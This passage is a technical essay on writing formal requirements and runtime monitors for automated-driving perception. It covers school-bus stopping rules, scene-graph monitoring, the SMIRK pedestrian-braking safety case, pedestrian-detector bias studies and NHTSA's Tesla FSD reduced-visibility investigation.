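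Let *signalling(b)* mean that school bus b has stopped with its red lights flashing or its arm out. Let p(b) mean that b is signalling, is on the car's road and is no more than 50 m ahead. One way to write the rule is:

*always, for every bus b, if p(b) then:*

*(1) eventually within 6 s, the car is stopped or b is no longer signalling;*

*(2) b stays ahead of the car until b is no longer signalling;*

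*(3) if the car is stopped, it stays stopped until b is no longer signalling.*

The numbers suit the Austin street, where the speed limit is 35 mph. A car braking from that speed at 3 m/s² takes 5.2 seconds and 41 m to stop. A car only 10 m away when the lights come on can't stop in time, so the formula needs an exception for it. The recording may also end while the bus is still signalling, so "until" must not require the signals to go off before the last frame.

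Line 1, the request-response pattern, isn't enough because a car could stop, set off again, pass the bus and halt at a traffic light within 6 seconds and still satisfy it. Line 2 forbids passing the bus, even at reduced speed. Line 3 is violated as soon as a stopped car sets off, so a monitor can react before the car reaches the children.

The Atlanta incident exposes a mistake in p(b). When the car stopped, it was still on the side street, so "on the car's road" was false and the formula didn't require the car to stay stopped. By the time it had turned onto the bus's road, it was already driving around the bus. The relation should therefore include roads the car is about to enter. Whether it should also include the far side of a divided road depends on state law.

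*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) surveys how engineers have formalised many other traffic rules. One group translated motorway rules from German law and the Vienna Convention into temporal logic, and later did the same for right-of-way rules at junctions. Another used the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL to verify rules such as keeping a safe distance. Encoding an entire traffic code is so much work that researchers often start with a small part of it.

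Rules that are reasonable separately can also conflict. In Waymo's account, one rule required the car to stay stopped and another required it to stop impeding a priority vehicle. The same bus could trigger both. A rulebook, as Manas and colleagues describe it, resolves such conflicts by ranking the rules. Waymo's correction amounts to changing the ranking so that not impeding other vehicles no longer takes priority over staying stopped for a signalling bus.

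The survey also describes an experimental planner that looks up the relevant law and uses a language model to interpret it. Near a school bus with flashing lights, the model's output is that the car should stop. That advice alone would not have prevented the failures behind the recall, because those cars stopped but then moved off.

### What must not matter

Several features of the scene have no bearing on the duty to stop:

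- the shade of the bus's paint, its lettering, and any dirt on it
- dawn, full sun or street lighting
- snow, bare trees or summer leaves
- how many children are waiting, and what they are wearing
- whether other drivers stop.

The invariance requirement should limit how much the paint can vary. Fading or a different shade of yellow should not change the network's answer, but painting the whole bus white may reasonably change it, because yellow helps people recognise a school bus. The colour of the warning lights matters because the rule refers to red ones.

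Lighting can be turned into an invariance requirement. Let x be a picture, let T(x; c) be the same scene with the daylight dimmed by an amount c, and let G be the software that turns a picture into a scene graph. Let s be the query "is there a signalling bus ahead?", which is true or false of a graph. The requirement is

*s(G(T(x; c))) = s(G(x)) for every c in C,*

where C covers only light in which people can still see the stop arm. Dimming must leave the warning lights at their own brightness, as dusk does, so darkening every pixel equally would be the wrong test.

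The formula for the rule has no terms for paint or daylight, so two identical sequences of graphs always get the same verdict. This is an advantage of working with graphs, but it covers only the step from graph to verdict. If the perception system leaves a bus out of the graph because its paint has faded, the verdict still depends on the paint, so the invariance test has to start from images.

The last item on the list concerns the whole car. An engineer could simulate the January scene twice, with and without the other cars passing, and require the Waymo to stay stopped in both runs while the bus is signalling. This two-run property is hard to satisfy because the three cars in the lane between the Waymo and the bus may have hidden part of the bus as they passed.

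### From picture to verdict

A scene-graph monitor works in three steps. *Scene Graph-based Driving Scenario Extraction for Automotive Egocentric Datasets* (Ramdhan, Dagenais and colleagues, 2026) describes a version for ordinary camera recordings.

In the first step, software builds a graph from each frame. An object detector finds the vehicles and people, and handwritten rules estimate the relations between them from the positions of their boxes. "Near", for example, means 18 to 30 m away. Ramdhan and colleagues started from the graph generator RoadScene2Vec, which assumes that every road has three lanes, that the car is always in the middle one, and that the camera never tilts. A bump in the road can therefore make the software place an object in the wrong lane. The researchers added a tracker because RoadScene2Vec didn't keep an object's label from one frame to the next. They also used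 a visual question-answering model to check each frame for an extended stop arm.

In the second step, a query over the graph returns "true" or "false". For the school bus, it can start at the car's node, follow the "ahead" relations to any buses on the same road, and check whether one of them is signalling. A flashing light is dark in some frames, so "lights flashing" should mean that the light was lit at some point in the last second or so.

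In the third step, a program compiles the temporal formula into a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed set of states that moves between them according to the query results. Logic on finite traces suits recordings, because each one has a last frame. Line 3 of the school bus rule needs three states. The next state depends on the current state and on what the latest graph contains:

| Current state | No signalling bus ahead | Signalling bus, car stopped | Signalling bus, car moving |
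|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Free | Waiting | Free |
| Waiting | Free | Waiting | Violated |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Violated |

Suppose a car waits for a signalling bus in frames 1 to 3 and sets off in frame 4. With correct graphs, the automaton is in "Waiting" until frame 3 and reaches "Violated" in frame 4. If the graph for frame 4 omits the bus, the automaton returns to "Free" instead. When the bus reappears in frame 5, the car is already moving, so the automaton stays in "Free" and doesn't record the violation.

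Engineers can reduce this problem by changing the rule for leaving "Waiting" so that a brief gap in detection doesn't end the wait. The automaton could leave only when a graph shows the same bus with its signals off, or after several seconds of graphs with no bus. The second condition is necessary because a bus may drive away while something hides it.

Toledo and others introduced this kind of monitoring in 2024 with the Scene Graph Language, in which engineers write queries about a graph. Woodlief and others followed in 2025 with Scene Flow Specifications. Their software, SceneFlow, runs temporal formulas as automata. These formulas can name an object in one graph and refer to it in later ones, as the school bus rule does with b. *Abstract Scene Graphs* (Saxena, Westphal and Fränzle, 2025) cites the 2024 work as evidence that publicly available driving software violates safety properties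 despite high benchmark scores.

### Rules drawn as graphs

Saxena and colleagues criticise both languages because developers have to learn a textual query language, which can introduce errors and makes a rule harder to discuss with people who don't know the language. They propose drawing the rule instead as an abstract scene graph that contains the required objects and relations, with conditions on their attributes.

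One example has a car, a lane and an obstacle whose speed must be zero. The car must start braking when it is at most 20 m from the obstacle. In a longer example, a car uses the oncoming lane to get around an obstacle. This example has five phases, and the first four set minimum distances, such as 30 m to the oncoming vehicle while changing lanes.

To check a scene, the monitor searches the scene graph for a part with the same types of objects and relations as the drawing, including the car itself. It then checks the conditions on speeds and distances. The search is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Saxena and colleagues say this limits the method's use while a car is driving. Their paper is a research preview with no experiments.

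The published algorithm doesn't suit conditional rules such as the one about school buses, because it returns "false" when it finds no match, and the paper treats "false" as a violation. If the drawing shows a signalling bus and a stopped car, every street without a school bus counts as a violation, when it should satisfy the rule vacuously. An engineer can avoid this by making two drawings, one for the precondition and one for the required behaviour, and checking the second only when the first matches.

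The algorithm also assumes that at most one part of the scene matches the drawing. If two school buses are ahead and only one is signalling, the algorithm may pick the one that isn't, find that its arm is not extended and stop searching. To check a rule that applies to every bus, an algorithm has to find all the matches.

### Searching recordings for stopped buses

A monitor can also look for situations instead of violations. Ramdhan and colleagues changed SceneFlow so that it reports when a formula becomes true, and used it to search driving recordings. With simplified notation, their formula for a stopped school bus is

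*( a school bus is present and its stop sign is extended ) and eventually not ( a school bus is present and its stop sign is extended ).*

The second half marks the end of the event, so the formula as written misses a bus whose stop sign is still out when the recording ends. This could easily happen in a 15-second clip.

Ramdhan and colleagues searched 850 clips from Argoverse 2, a public driving dataset. Some clips contain school buses, but none of the buses stops and extends its stop sign, so any driving system would satisfy the school bus rule vacuously. To test the search, they had to add seven dashcam videos from the internet that show stopped school buses.

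Over the combined set, the search had to find each event for at least half of its duration and follow the right vehicle.

| Event | Number of events | Found | False reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| School bus present | 54 | 31 | 1 |
| School bus stopped with sign out | 7 | 4 | 9 |

These counts follow from the published rates. Most of the missed buses were partly hidden behind something else. The software still found a bus at some point in every clip that had one, so a per-clip score would be perfect. That score is misleading for a monitor, which needs the detection while the car is approaching the bus.

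The per-clip results for the stop sign overstate how well the software performs. It found a stop sign in all seven dashcam videos and wrongly reported one in seven other clips, so it was right about 99.2% of the clips without an extended sign. But most of those clips contain no school bus, and the software never reported a bus in a clip without one. All seven false reports must therefore come from the 47 to 54 clips that show a bus with its sign folded in, which gives a false alarm rate of 13% to 15% for those clips.

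Some errors occurred when the bus stood at right angles to the camera, so that the folded sign was visible. The model processed one image at a time, so it couldn't detect the sign moving. The seven videos were relatively easy, because Ramdhan and colleagues chose steady ones in which a person could clearly see the stop sign.

Such searches can also show which conditions a dataset lacks. Ramdhan and colleagues found 1,304 cases in which the car followed another vehicle, and 55 in which a vehicle cut in from the right. None of them was in rain or snow, so a car maker can't use those cases to check that its system behaves the same in every season.

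### A bus that isn't in the graph

If the perception component misses a bus, a monitor that uses the same component also misses it, so the car vacuously satisfies the rule as it drives past. The steering networks had the same circular precondition, but this system may be in use on the road.

Suppose a car meets 1,000 signalling buses. Its perception misses 20, and the car passes all 20. A planning fault makes it pass another 10. The monitor reports 10 violations when there were 30.

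In a simulator, engineers can avoid the problem by building the graph from the simulator's own record of every object. Such a graph never misses a bus or confuses two of them, so a violation is a fault in how the simulated car behaves. A real car has no such record, and the difference may be large, as Ramdhan and colleagues found when they replaced the camera estimates in their graphs with human-checked or multi-sensor data from Argoverse 2, a dataset of real driving. The table gives F1 scores.

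| Graph built from | Following another car within 30 m | Car cutting in from the right |
|---|---|---|
| Camera and tracker | 0.238 | 0.327 |
| The same, with annotated positions and speeds | 0.423 | 0.813 |
| The same, with a detailed map | 0.607 | 0.855 |
| The same, accepting the wrong vehicle | 0.802 | 0.855 |

With the camera alone, the software reported that the car was following another in over 90% of the clips where it wasn't. The last row shows that, on average, the tracker split each vehicle's path into 1.6 pieces and the longest piece covered only 64% of the time the vehicle was in view. A formula that follows one bus from frame to frame can't work reliably on such tracks.

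The better graphs also had an advantage in this comparison, because the correct answers came from rules over the same annotations and maps that went into those graphs, which guaranteed some of the agreement. The camera graphs came from RoadScene2Vec, a crude generator whose detector wasn't trained specifically on driving, so a commercial system should do better. Even so, given the camera graphs' low scores, a formula that works in a simulator needs testing again on graphs from the real car.

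One answer to the objection is that a monitor can be useful without catching every failure. By Waymo's account, the recalled software had been yielding to the bus before it moved the car. A monitor with the same perception could have detected those violations of line 3, because the bus was in view and the fault wasn't in perception.

The January incident is a harder case because the software may have recorded the assistant's "No" as a fact about the bus. A monitor relying on that record would also have treated the signals as off. The monitor should keep what the sensors detected separate from what the assistant said, and treat a disagreement between them as a reason to stay stopped. The NTSB doesn't say what the car's own perception system had detected, so it is unclear whether this would have helped.

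Another answer is to compare graphs from different sensors. In *Assured Autonomy with Neuro-Symbolic Perception*, Hallyburton and Pajic (2025) build one graph from the camera and another from the lidar, then look for relations that don't match. They designed the check for attacks that shift an object in the lidar data, sometimes by over 40 m, while its outline in the camera image barely changes. In a simulated scene with a car, a van, a bicycle and a truck, the attack moved the van. The two graphs then placed the van differently relative to the truck, which exposed the attack.

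This early feasibility study shows one simulated scene in detail. The idea could help when the camera misses a bus, since lidar can detect a large vehicle whatever its colour. It would help less with the signals. Lidar might pick up the shape of a stop arm at close range, but not a flashing light, which doesn't change the shape of the bus. A truck parked in front of the bus can also block both sensors.

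Software can also infer missing objects from their surroundings. One method in the survey by Manas and colleagues does this with a knowledge graph of driving scenes, and its first guess was right 87% of the time on two public datasets. Children at the kerb and a line of stopped cars could suggest a hidden school bus. In Austin, though, the other cars kept driving, so software that learned from their behaviour could have drawn the wrong conclusion.

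The bus itself can supply the missing information. The bus in the January incident had cameras that record vehicles passing its extended stop arms. These cameras don't depend on the taxi's perception, so they also record cases in which the taxi never detected the bus, which makes them useful for counting failures afterwards. To prevent a failure, the car needs the information sooner. School Bus Fleet describes a commercial system that shows drivers a dashboard warning when a school bus is stopped ahead. A driverless car could use such a message as a second source for the precondition, but it would still need its own perception for buses that don't send one.

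The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while students were being picked up and dropped off. This simpler restriction would narrow the operational design domain by time of day and would require only a clock. In November 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had complied or planned to. Education Week reported in January 2026 that the district was repeating its request.

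## Pedestrian detection from hazard to written requirement

The rule about school buses comes from state law, but for many other perception functions, engineers have to write the requirement themselves, starting from the harm they want to prevent. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) did this in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* for SMIRK, a system that brakes automatically for pedestrians. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real vehicle. They published its code, images and safety case (the documented argument that the system is safe enough), so outsiders can check the numbers.

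SMIRK's radar detects objects ahead and calculates the time to a collision. When this falls below 4 seconds, a neural network checks the latest camera picture for a pedestrian. If it finds one, a second network, the anomaly filter, rejects the picture if it differs too much from the training pictures. If the detection passes this filter and a final plausibility check, the car brakes as hard as it can. The operational design domain is deliberately small, covering only rural roads in clear daylight, with at most one pedestrian, no other traffic, and a top speed of 70 km/h.

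### Two hazards

The project partners identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which is likely to be fatal, though the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something else, which Borg and colleagues call ghost braking. This can be fatal too, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. The top-level requirement is therefore that SMIRK brakes if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. In temporal logic, this becomes two conditional requirements:

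*always( a pedestrian is on a collision course, less than 4 s away → eventually within t, the car brakes )*

*always( the car brakes → a pedestrian is on a collision course ).*

The second requirement rules out a simpler design. Salay and Czarnecki advise engineers to use machine learning only for functions they can't specify completely, and point out that a stricter requirement sometimes makes machine learning unnecessary. A car that avoids every obstacle also avoids every pedestrian, and ordinary software can detect obstacles from radar and lidar data. But SMIRK's developers count braking for a traffic cone as ghost braking, so they need a component that can tell a cone from a person.

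### From braking distance to detection range

At 70 km/h, or 19.4 m/s, a pedestrian standing in the road is 4 seconds away at a distance of 4 × 19.4 = 78 m. This is presumably why most of SMIRK's numerical requirements apply within 80 m. Borg and colleagues checked the 4-second threshold by calculating braking distances for different speeds. For the top speed, assuming that the car slows at 7 m/s² on dry asphalt, the calculation is

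*braking distance = v² / 2a = 19.4² / 14 = 27 m.*

That leaves 78 − 27 = 51 m, which the car covers in 2.6 seconds. The time limit t in the first formula can therefore be at most 2.6 seconds, or 26 pictures at 10 per second. On a wet road, where the car might slow at only 4 m/s², the limit would be 1.6 seconds.

A pedestrian running towards the car at nearly 15 km/h, the fastest SMIRK has to handle, is about 94 m away 4 seconds before a collision. The requirements don't cover the first 14 m of that approach.

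In simulation, SMIRK braked in all 25 test scenarios with a pedestrian and avoided a collision in 23. In one of the other two, a pedestrian 20 m away ran towards the car at 3 m/s while the car drove at 16 m/s. The car hit the pedestrian at 15.99 m/s. At those speeds, the two would meet in about a second. Half a second of hard braking would have cut the car's speed by about 3.5 m/s, so the car must have started braking just before the impact. The reported delay between the radar's warning and the start of braking was zero, so the radar probably gave its warning very late.

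The test could not reveal this, because it measured the delay from the radar's warning. The written requirement has the same weakness, because it requires the network to identify a pedestrian *when the radar reports* a time to collision below 4 seconds. If the radar never reports the pedestrian, SMIRK satisfies the requirement vacuously. The simulator has the true position of every pedestrian, so the developers could have based the precondition on that instead.

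### Where the percentages come from

The required accuracy, unlike the detection range, doesn't follow from speed and braking. Borg and colleagues adapted most of their requirements from *Assuring the Safety of Machine Learning for Pedestrian Detection at Crossings* (Gauerhof, Hawkins and Picardi, 2020). They took the 93% accuracy figure from an example, also about a pedestrian crossing, in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021). They then confirmed by experiment that 93% was suitable for SMIRK.

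A network with 93% accuracy might miss every pedestrian in 7% of frames, scattered over the approach, and the car would lose a fraction of a second. A second network with the same accuracy might miss the same 7% of pedestrians in every frame, and the car would hit them. SMIRK therefore also requires that, in 99% of five-frame sequences, the network miss a pedestrian in at most one frame. The second network would fail this requirement because it would miss the pedestrian in all five frames of about 7% of sequences.

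The table shows the results on pictures that the developers kept separate from training.

| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per picture within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses | at most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

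Neither version of SMIRK meets all the written requirements. The detector alone produces too many false detections, and the filter that removes them causes too many consecutive misses. Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK with the filter meets every requirement, but for the last row they compared the result with a limit of 3%, while the written requirement allows only 1%.

Borg and colleagues calculated the percentages in the first row by dividing by all pictures, including the 3.7% without a pedestrian, so even a perfect detector would score only 96.3%.

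### Performance and robustness

Hawkins and colleagues divide safety requirements on a learned component into two kinds, and a safety case must include both. Performance requirements set measurable targets, such as the limits in the table. Robustness requirements concern how well the component handles inputs that are similar but not identical to its training data.

To write robustness requirements, they recommend listing the "dimensions of variation" in the input. Some come from the subject itself, such as differences between people, some from outside, such as the weather or the limits of a sensor, and some from the known ways in which the technology fails. For the crossing, their example requirements are that the component must perform as required throughout a defined range of lighting, and that it must identify a person "irrespective of their pose with respect to the camera". The developers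 then have to collect data that covers each dimension.

SMIRK's requirements name pose, size and appearance in the same way. "Irrespective" has no number attached and has at least two meanings. It can mean that the network finds enough people in every pose, which is a performance requirement applied to each group of pictures. It can also mean that the network's output stays the same when only the pose changes, which is invariance. Borg and colleagues used the first meaning. They split the test pictures into groups, such as walking, running, male, female and child, and treated similar results across the groups as evidence of robustness.

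### The road worker

The test pictures contain three simulated people: a woman in business clothes, a child and a male construction worker. The results for one of them were much worse with the anomaly filter on. The table shows how many pictures of each person the system missed.

| Person | Missed by detector alone | Missed with anomaly filter |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 74 | 87 |
| Child | 4,126 | 4,329 |
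| Construction worker | 54 | 2,600 |

The safety case labels these groups female, children and male. But the test set includes only one man, so the group results can't separate the effect of sex from that of clothing. His working clothes are a likelier explanation than his sex, because the filter had learned from two other men and one woman, none of whom wore working clothes.

All the extra misses occurred within 50 m of the car. Each person appears in roughly 29,000 pictures at that range, so the filter rejected the construction worker in almost 9% of them. That exceeds the 7% limit, although the average over all three people is 3.2%. Borg and colleagues checked the limits separately for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, and found that the results for children met them.

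Once the filter rejects an object, SMIRK also treats that object as an anomaly from then on. At 40 km/h, the 4-second threshold corresponds to 44 m, which is within the range where the filter makes these mistakes. A single wrong rejection at that point could stop SMIRK from ever braking for the worker. SMIRK did brake in all four listed scenarios with him, but a problem that affects 9% of pictures could easily not show up in four scenarios.

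Within 80 m, SMIRK with the filter missed fewer than 1% of the pictures of the child. Beyond 80 m, it missed 24% because the child covers very few pixels. The requirements exclude those misses because SMIRK may not drive faster than 70 km/h, but at 90 km/h the same 4-second threshold would require detection from 100 m.

### Whom real detectors miss

SMIRK's pedestrians are a few computer models, but Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, tested eight pedestrian detectors on real street pictures. The pictures came from three public collections, CityPersons, EuroCity Persons and BDD100K, with EuroCity's day and night pictures treated as separate datasets. They labelled the sex of 16,070 pedestrians and the age group of 20,115. For skin tone, they used existing labels for 3,513 people in BDD100K because the European pictures showed too few people with dark skin. The table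 gives the miss rate, the share of labelled pedestrians that a detector fails to find, averaged over the eight detectors.

| Group | All pictures | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.75% | 18.80% | 37.72% |
| Children | 43.89% | 41.25% | 63.20% |
| Male | 20.32% | 17.24% | 33.20% |
| Female | 21.52% | 17.32% | 36.57% |
| Light skin | 30.15% | 27.31% | 47.17% |
| Dark skin | 29.71% | 27.16% | 44.01% |

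Every detector missed children significantly more often than adults. Faster R-CNN, which had one of the lowest overall miss rates, missed 26.06% of children and 5.24% of adults. The data included only 591 children, and the published percentages imply that just 71 of them were in night pictures, so the night figure is uncertain. But the gap appeared in all four datasets.

For skin tone, the average difference is small, but individual detectors show larger differences in both directions. RetinaNet missed 8.33% of light-skinned people and 4.44% of dark-skinned people. CSP, a detector designed specifically for pedestrians, missed 61.38% and 64.77%, respectively. Only three of the eight differences were statistically significant, and in all three the detector missed light-skinned people more often. This is evidence against a general tendency of these eight detectors to miss dark-skinned people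 more often, but a manufacturer uses a particular detector, whose difference may be larger than the average.

Li and colleagues suggest that detectors miss children more often than adults because children appear smaller in the image. This is plausible and fits SMIRK's results at long range. To check whether the small number of children had distorted the result, they repeated the comparison after removing up to 80% of the adults at random. The gap remained, but this was to be expected, because removing adults at random doesn't systematically change the share of adults that a detector misses. Comparing children with adults who appear equally tall would better test whether size explains the gap.

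### Equal averages and unchanged answers

Even if a detector has equal miss rates for two groups, its output can still depend on the attribute that separates them. Suppose a detector has the average miss rates for light and dark skin, 30.15% and 29.71%, on the same set of scenes, with only the person's skin tone altered. By the bounds on the flip rate, its output could change in as few as 0.44% of the scenes or as many as 59.86%. At the upper end, every person missed with one skin tone would be detected with the other, even though the two miss rates are nearly equal.

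Unequal miss rates also do not prove that the attribute causes the difference, because the groups may appear in different places. To test for causation, a tester has to keep the scene fixed and change only that attribute, as in the recolouring tests on faces.

SMIRK's pictures suit this test, although Borg and colleagues didn't use them this way. Each simulated person went through the same 616 scripted scenarios, with the same speeds, angles and distances. A tester can therefore pair each picture of the construction worker with the matching picture of the woman and count how often SMIRK detects only one of them. In the published totals, SMIRK with the filter missed 3.85% of the worker's pictures and 0.13% of the woman's, so if the pictures pair up exactly, its output differs in 3.7% to 4.0% of pairs. Without the filter, the figure is at most 0.2%. The filter therefore caused nearly all of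 SMIRK's dependence on which of the two adults was in the road.

Even this comparison changes clothes, body shape and sex at once. Changing only age may be impossible, because a child as tall as an adult is no longer a typical child. A requirement that the detector produce the same result for a child and an adult at the same spot must therefore allow their sizes to differ. The size difference makes the requirement harder to meet, but a driver would expect the car to brake for either.

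An invariance test on matched scenes shows whether a detector's output depends on who the pedestrian is, but it can't replace comparing miss rates across groups to see who is at greater risk. A detector may respond identically to a child and an adult in any given place and still miss more children on real streets, because children more often step out from behind parked cars.

### Invariants in a standard written for complete specifications

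ISO 26262, the standard for the functional safety of road vehicles, covers hazards caused by malfunctions. It assumes that developers can specify each software component completely and check each stage of the design against its specification. Part 6, on software, lists 83 development methods. Salay and Czarnecki calculated what share of the verification and testing methods remain usable for learned software, giving more weight to the highly recommended ones. Without a specification, about half remain usable, even if engineers can interpret the model. If there is a specification but engineers can't interpret the model, 97% of the testing methods remain usable, but only 26% of the verification methods do.

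Since nobody can specify a pedestrian completely, Salay and Czarnecki propose changing the standard's requirement. Developers would write the strongest partial specification they can, together with requirements on the training and test data. They would also have to show that the two together adequately cover the possible inputs, to compensate for what the specification leaves out.

The specification includes invariants because they constrain the network where no rule gives the right answer. For example, an invariant can require that moving a person one pixel to the right does not change whether the network detects a pedestrian. This rules out networks that the other requirements would allow. If engineers had a complete specification of "pedestrian", they could derive the invariant from it, and listing it would add no information.

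An invariant can also guide development before testing begins. Salay and Czarnecki suggest using it to choose a type of network that already has the property, to generate more training images, or to penalise violations during training. Once the system is in use, software can check the output against the partial specification and treat a violation as a fault.

The main weakness of the proposal is the word "strongest", because developers can always add another invariant and an assessor has no obvious way to decide that the list is long enough. Developers also have to pair the invariants with performance requirements, as in the AMLAS guidance, because a network that never reports a pedestrian satisfies every invariant.

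### What the newer standards leave open

ISO 21448 covers hazards that occur without a malfunction, such as when a detector works as designed but fails to recognise a person. Borg and colleagues followed a draft of it for SMIRK. Developers first analyse the risks and look for conditions that could trigger dangerous behaviour. They then test the system in known dangerous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and change the system if the remaining risk is too high.

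Borg and colleagues write that standards of this kind set high-level requirements and leave each organisation to decide how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient. In 2018, Salay and Czarnecki likewise found that an earlier draft dealt with performance limits in the hazard analysis and in vehicle tests but set no specific requirements for developing the software. A developer following this process could use an invariance test or another method as evidence.

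The AMLAS guidance is more specific because it makes robustness requirements compulsory, but it lets the developer choose the dimensions and the measure. SMIRK's safety case followed the guidance and reported separate results for each group, but it did not compare matched scenes. An assessor who wants evidence of invariance would have to ask for a flip rate and a limit on it.

Borg and colleagues also mention ISO 8800, on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, and work organised by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency. Both were among the efforts in 2022 to supplement safety standards that don't fully apply to machine learning.

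### A list that is never finished

The most serious objection to requirements over named dimensions is that no list of dimensions is complete. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that in an open environment even a credible set of concrete safety requirements is very hard to formalise, let alone a complete one.

SMIRK shows how easily gaps arise. Its first requirements covered pose but not size or appearance, which the developers added only after a formal review by the project partners. The simulator's catalogue also limited the appearances they could cover, since it had boys but no girls and male road workers but no female ones. They could examine fairness only by sex and age. Li and colleagues used real pictures but left out disability because they could not identify it reliably from a vehicle's camera, so neither study includes people in wheelchairs.

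Developers can reply that the list doesn't have to be complete at the start if they keep monitoring the system in use. Under ISO 21448, once someone finds an unknown dangerous scenario, it becomes a known one and developers have to deal with it. SMIRK's design would suit this approach. If it recorded every object on a collision course that the radar detected and the camera software rejected, people could review the pictures and would soon find the construction worker.

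Monitoring can also reveal missed people indirectly. Salay and Czarnecki suggest comparing a system's results over many inputs with a known distribution, such as that of pedestrians' heights. Suppose that 12% of the pedestrians on a fleet's routes are children, and that the detector has the average miss rates from Li and colleagues' study. Of every 10,000 pedestrians, it finds 673 of the 1,200 children and 6,710 of the 8,800 adults. Children make up only 9.1% of the people it reports, and over thousands of reports that difference is too large to be chance. The comparison requires no labelled pictures, but the true share of children has to come from another source, such as a street survey.

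Relying on fleet data to find unlisted conditions has limits in a safety-critical system. The fleet has to meet a condition before anyone can learn from it, and the first person it affects may be injured. If neither the radar nor the camera detects a pedestrian, there is nothing to review. Rare conditions also take a long time to appear. Even if every failure were noticed, a fleet would have to drive 3 million kilometres without one to show, with 95% confidence, that such failures occur less than once per million kilometres on similar roads. A new version of the software can change the failure rate, so kilometres driven with the old version may no longer count as evidence.

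## Sun glare and fog, where invariance is the wrong requirement

SMIRK's operational design domain excludes fog, but people drive ordinary cars through fog, dust and low sun. On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into how Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) performs in such conditions. FSD is a driver-assistance system, so the driver must watch the road and intervene when necessary. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla with FSD engaged entered an area where sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One of the cars hit and killed a pedestrian.

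A camera can't see through dense fog, so requiring the same output in fog as in clear air would be a mistake. The system should instead detect the loss of visibility early enough for the car or the driver to respond.

### Nine crashes

FSD relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began dropping radar in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system, software meant to recognise when the cameras' view is too poor and warn the driver. In 2024, NHTSA described the alleged problem as a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility. By March 2026, the agency had narrowed the allegation to the degradation detection system failing to detect a degraded state and warn the driver.

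On 18 March 2026, NHTSA closed its preliminary evaluation and opened an engineering analysis, a step it must take before it can seek a recall, according to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026). NHTSA's closing document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), reports nine crashes, one of them fatal. Its opening document for the engineering analysis, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, up from 2,410,002, and lists six more incidents to examine.

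NHTSA's review found that, in the crashes it examined, the system did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA is more cautious about the general allegation. It writes that the data "raise concerns" that the system, both in its original form and after an update, fails to detect poor visibility or to warn drivers appropriately, but it does not conclude that the cars have a defect.

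Tesla reported the fatal crash on 27 June 2024, seven months after it happened, and began developing the update the next day. Tesla's analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. In March 2026, NHTSA didn't yet know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had received it.

The true number of crashes may be higher, because Tesla described limitations in its data and labels that NHTSA believes could have led to under-reporting. A crash rate also can't be calculated from the nine crashes alone. NHTSA has asked Tesla for its monthly mileage since July 2024 in each driving mode, but a rate for fog or glare would require the mileage driven in those conditions.

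The mileage request is one of 24 in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July with replies due by 12 August. NHTSA writes that the drivers may not have known that FSD couldn't handle the conditions or that they had to intervene. It also asks whether several public statements are accurate, including Tesla's claim that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions". Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), published after a crash on 13 October, still lists the investigation as an engineering analysis, with no resulting recall.

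### One formula for shadows, another for fog

A faint shadow darkens a stopped car but leaves it visible, so the output should not change. With T(x; c) again standing for picture x after a change of strength c, the requirement is

*if c is in C, then F(T(x; c)) = F(x),*

where C contains only shadows that leave the needed information in the picture. The ranges that people tolerate are one way to set that limit.

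Dense fog removes the information, so the requirement has to concern the car's response. Let r be the distance at which the perception component can still reliably detect an obstacle, and let s be the distance the car needs to stop from its current speed:

*always( r < s → eventually within t, ( s ≤ r or the driver has taken over ) ).*

The car can satisfy this by slowing down, handing over control or stopping, since a stationary car has a stopping distance of zero. As with the school bus, a full version of the requirement would also have to prevent the car from speeding up again too early.

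Suppose the camera's range in fog is 50 m and the car brakes at 7 m/s², the dry-road figure from SMIRK. If the software reacts within half a second, the car can stop in that distance from about 23 m/s (83 km/h). If a driver has to react instead and takes 1.5 seconds, the limit falls to about 18 m/s (65 km/h).

At 30 m/s (108 km/h), the same driver covers 45 m before braking and another 64 m while braking, so the alert must come at least 3.6 seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. NHTSA asks Tesla for the intervals that t would have to cover, including how long the system takes to recognise an obscurity after it comes into view, and how long it then takes to alert the driver.

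The value of r must come from a source other than the system under test. Otherwise, a system that detects no reduced visibility would satisfy the requirement vacuously. NHTSA's letter avoids this problem by counting a crash if the car detected the reduced visibility, a later assessment identified it, or a consumer alleged it.

The formula that applies to glare depends on the sensors. NHTSA defines reduced visibility as circumstances that the vehicle can't clear and that stop the system from properly classifying objects or the path ahead. Ordinary rain and darkness may not qualify, because wipers and headlights can deal with them. In April 2025, Tesla said that a technique it calls direct photon counting eliminates the degradation that glare causes. If tests confirm this, FSD's output should be the same with and without glare, as it should be for the faint shadow. NHTSA has asked for any such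 tests.

### How guessing gets the better score

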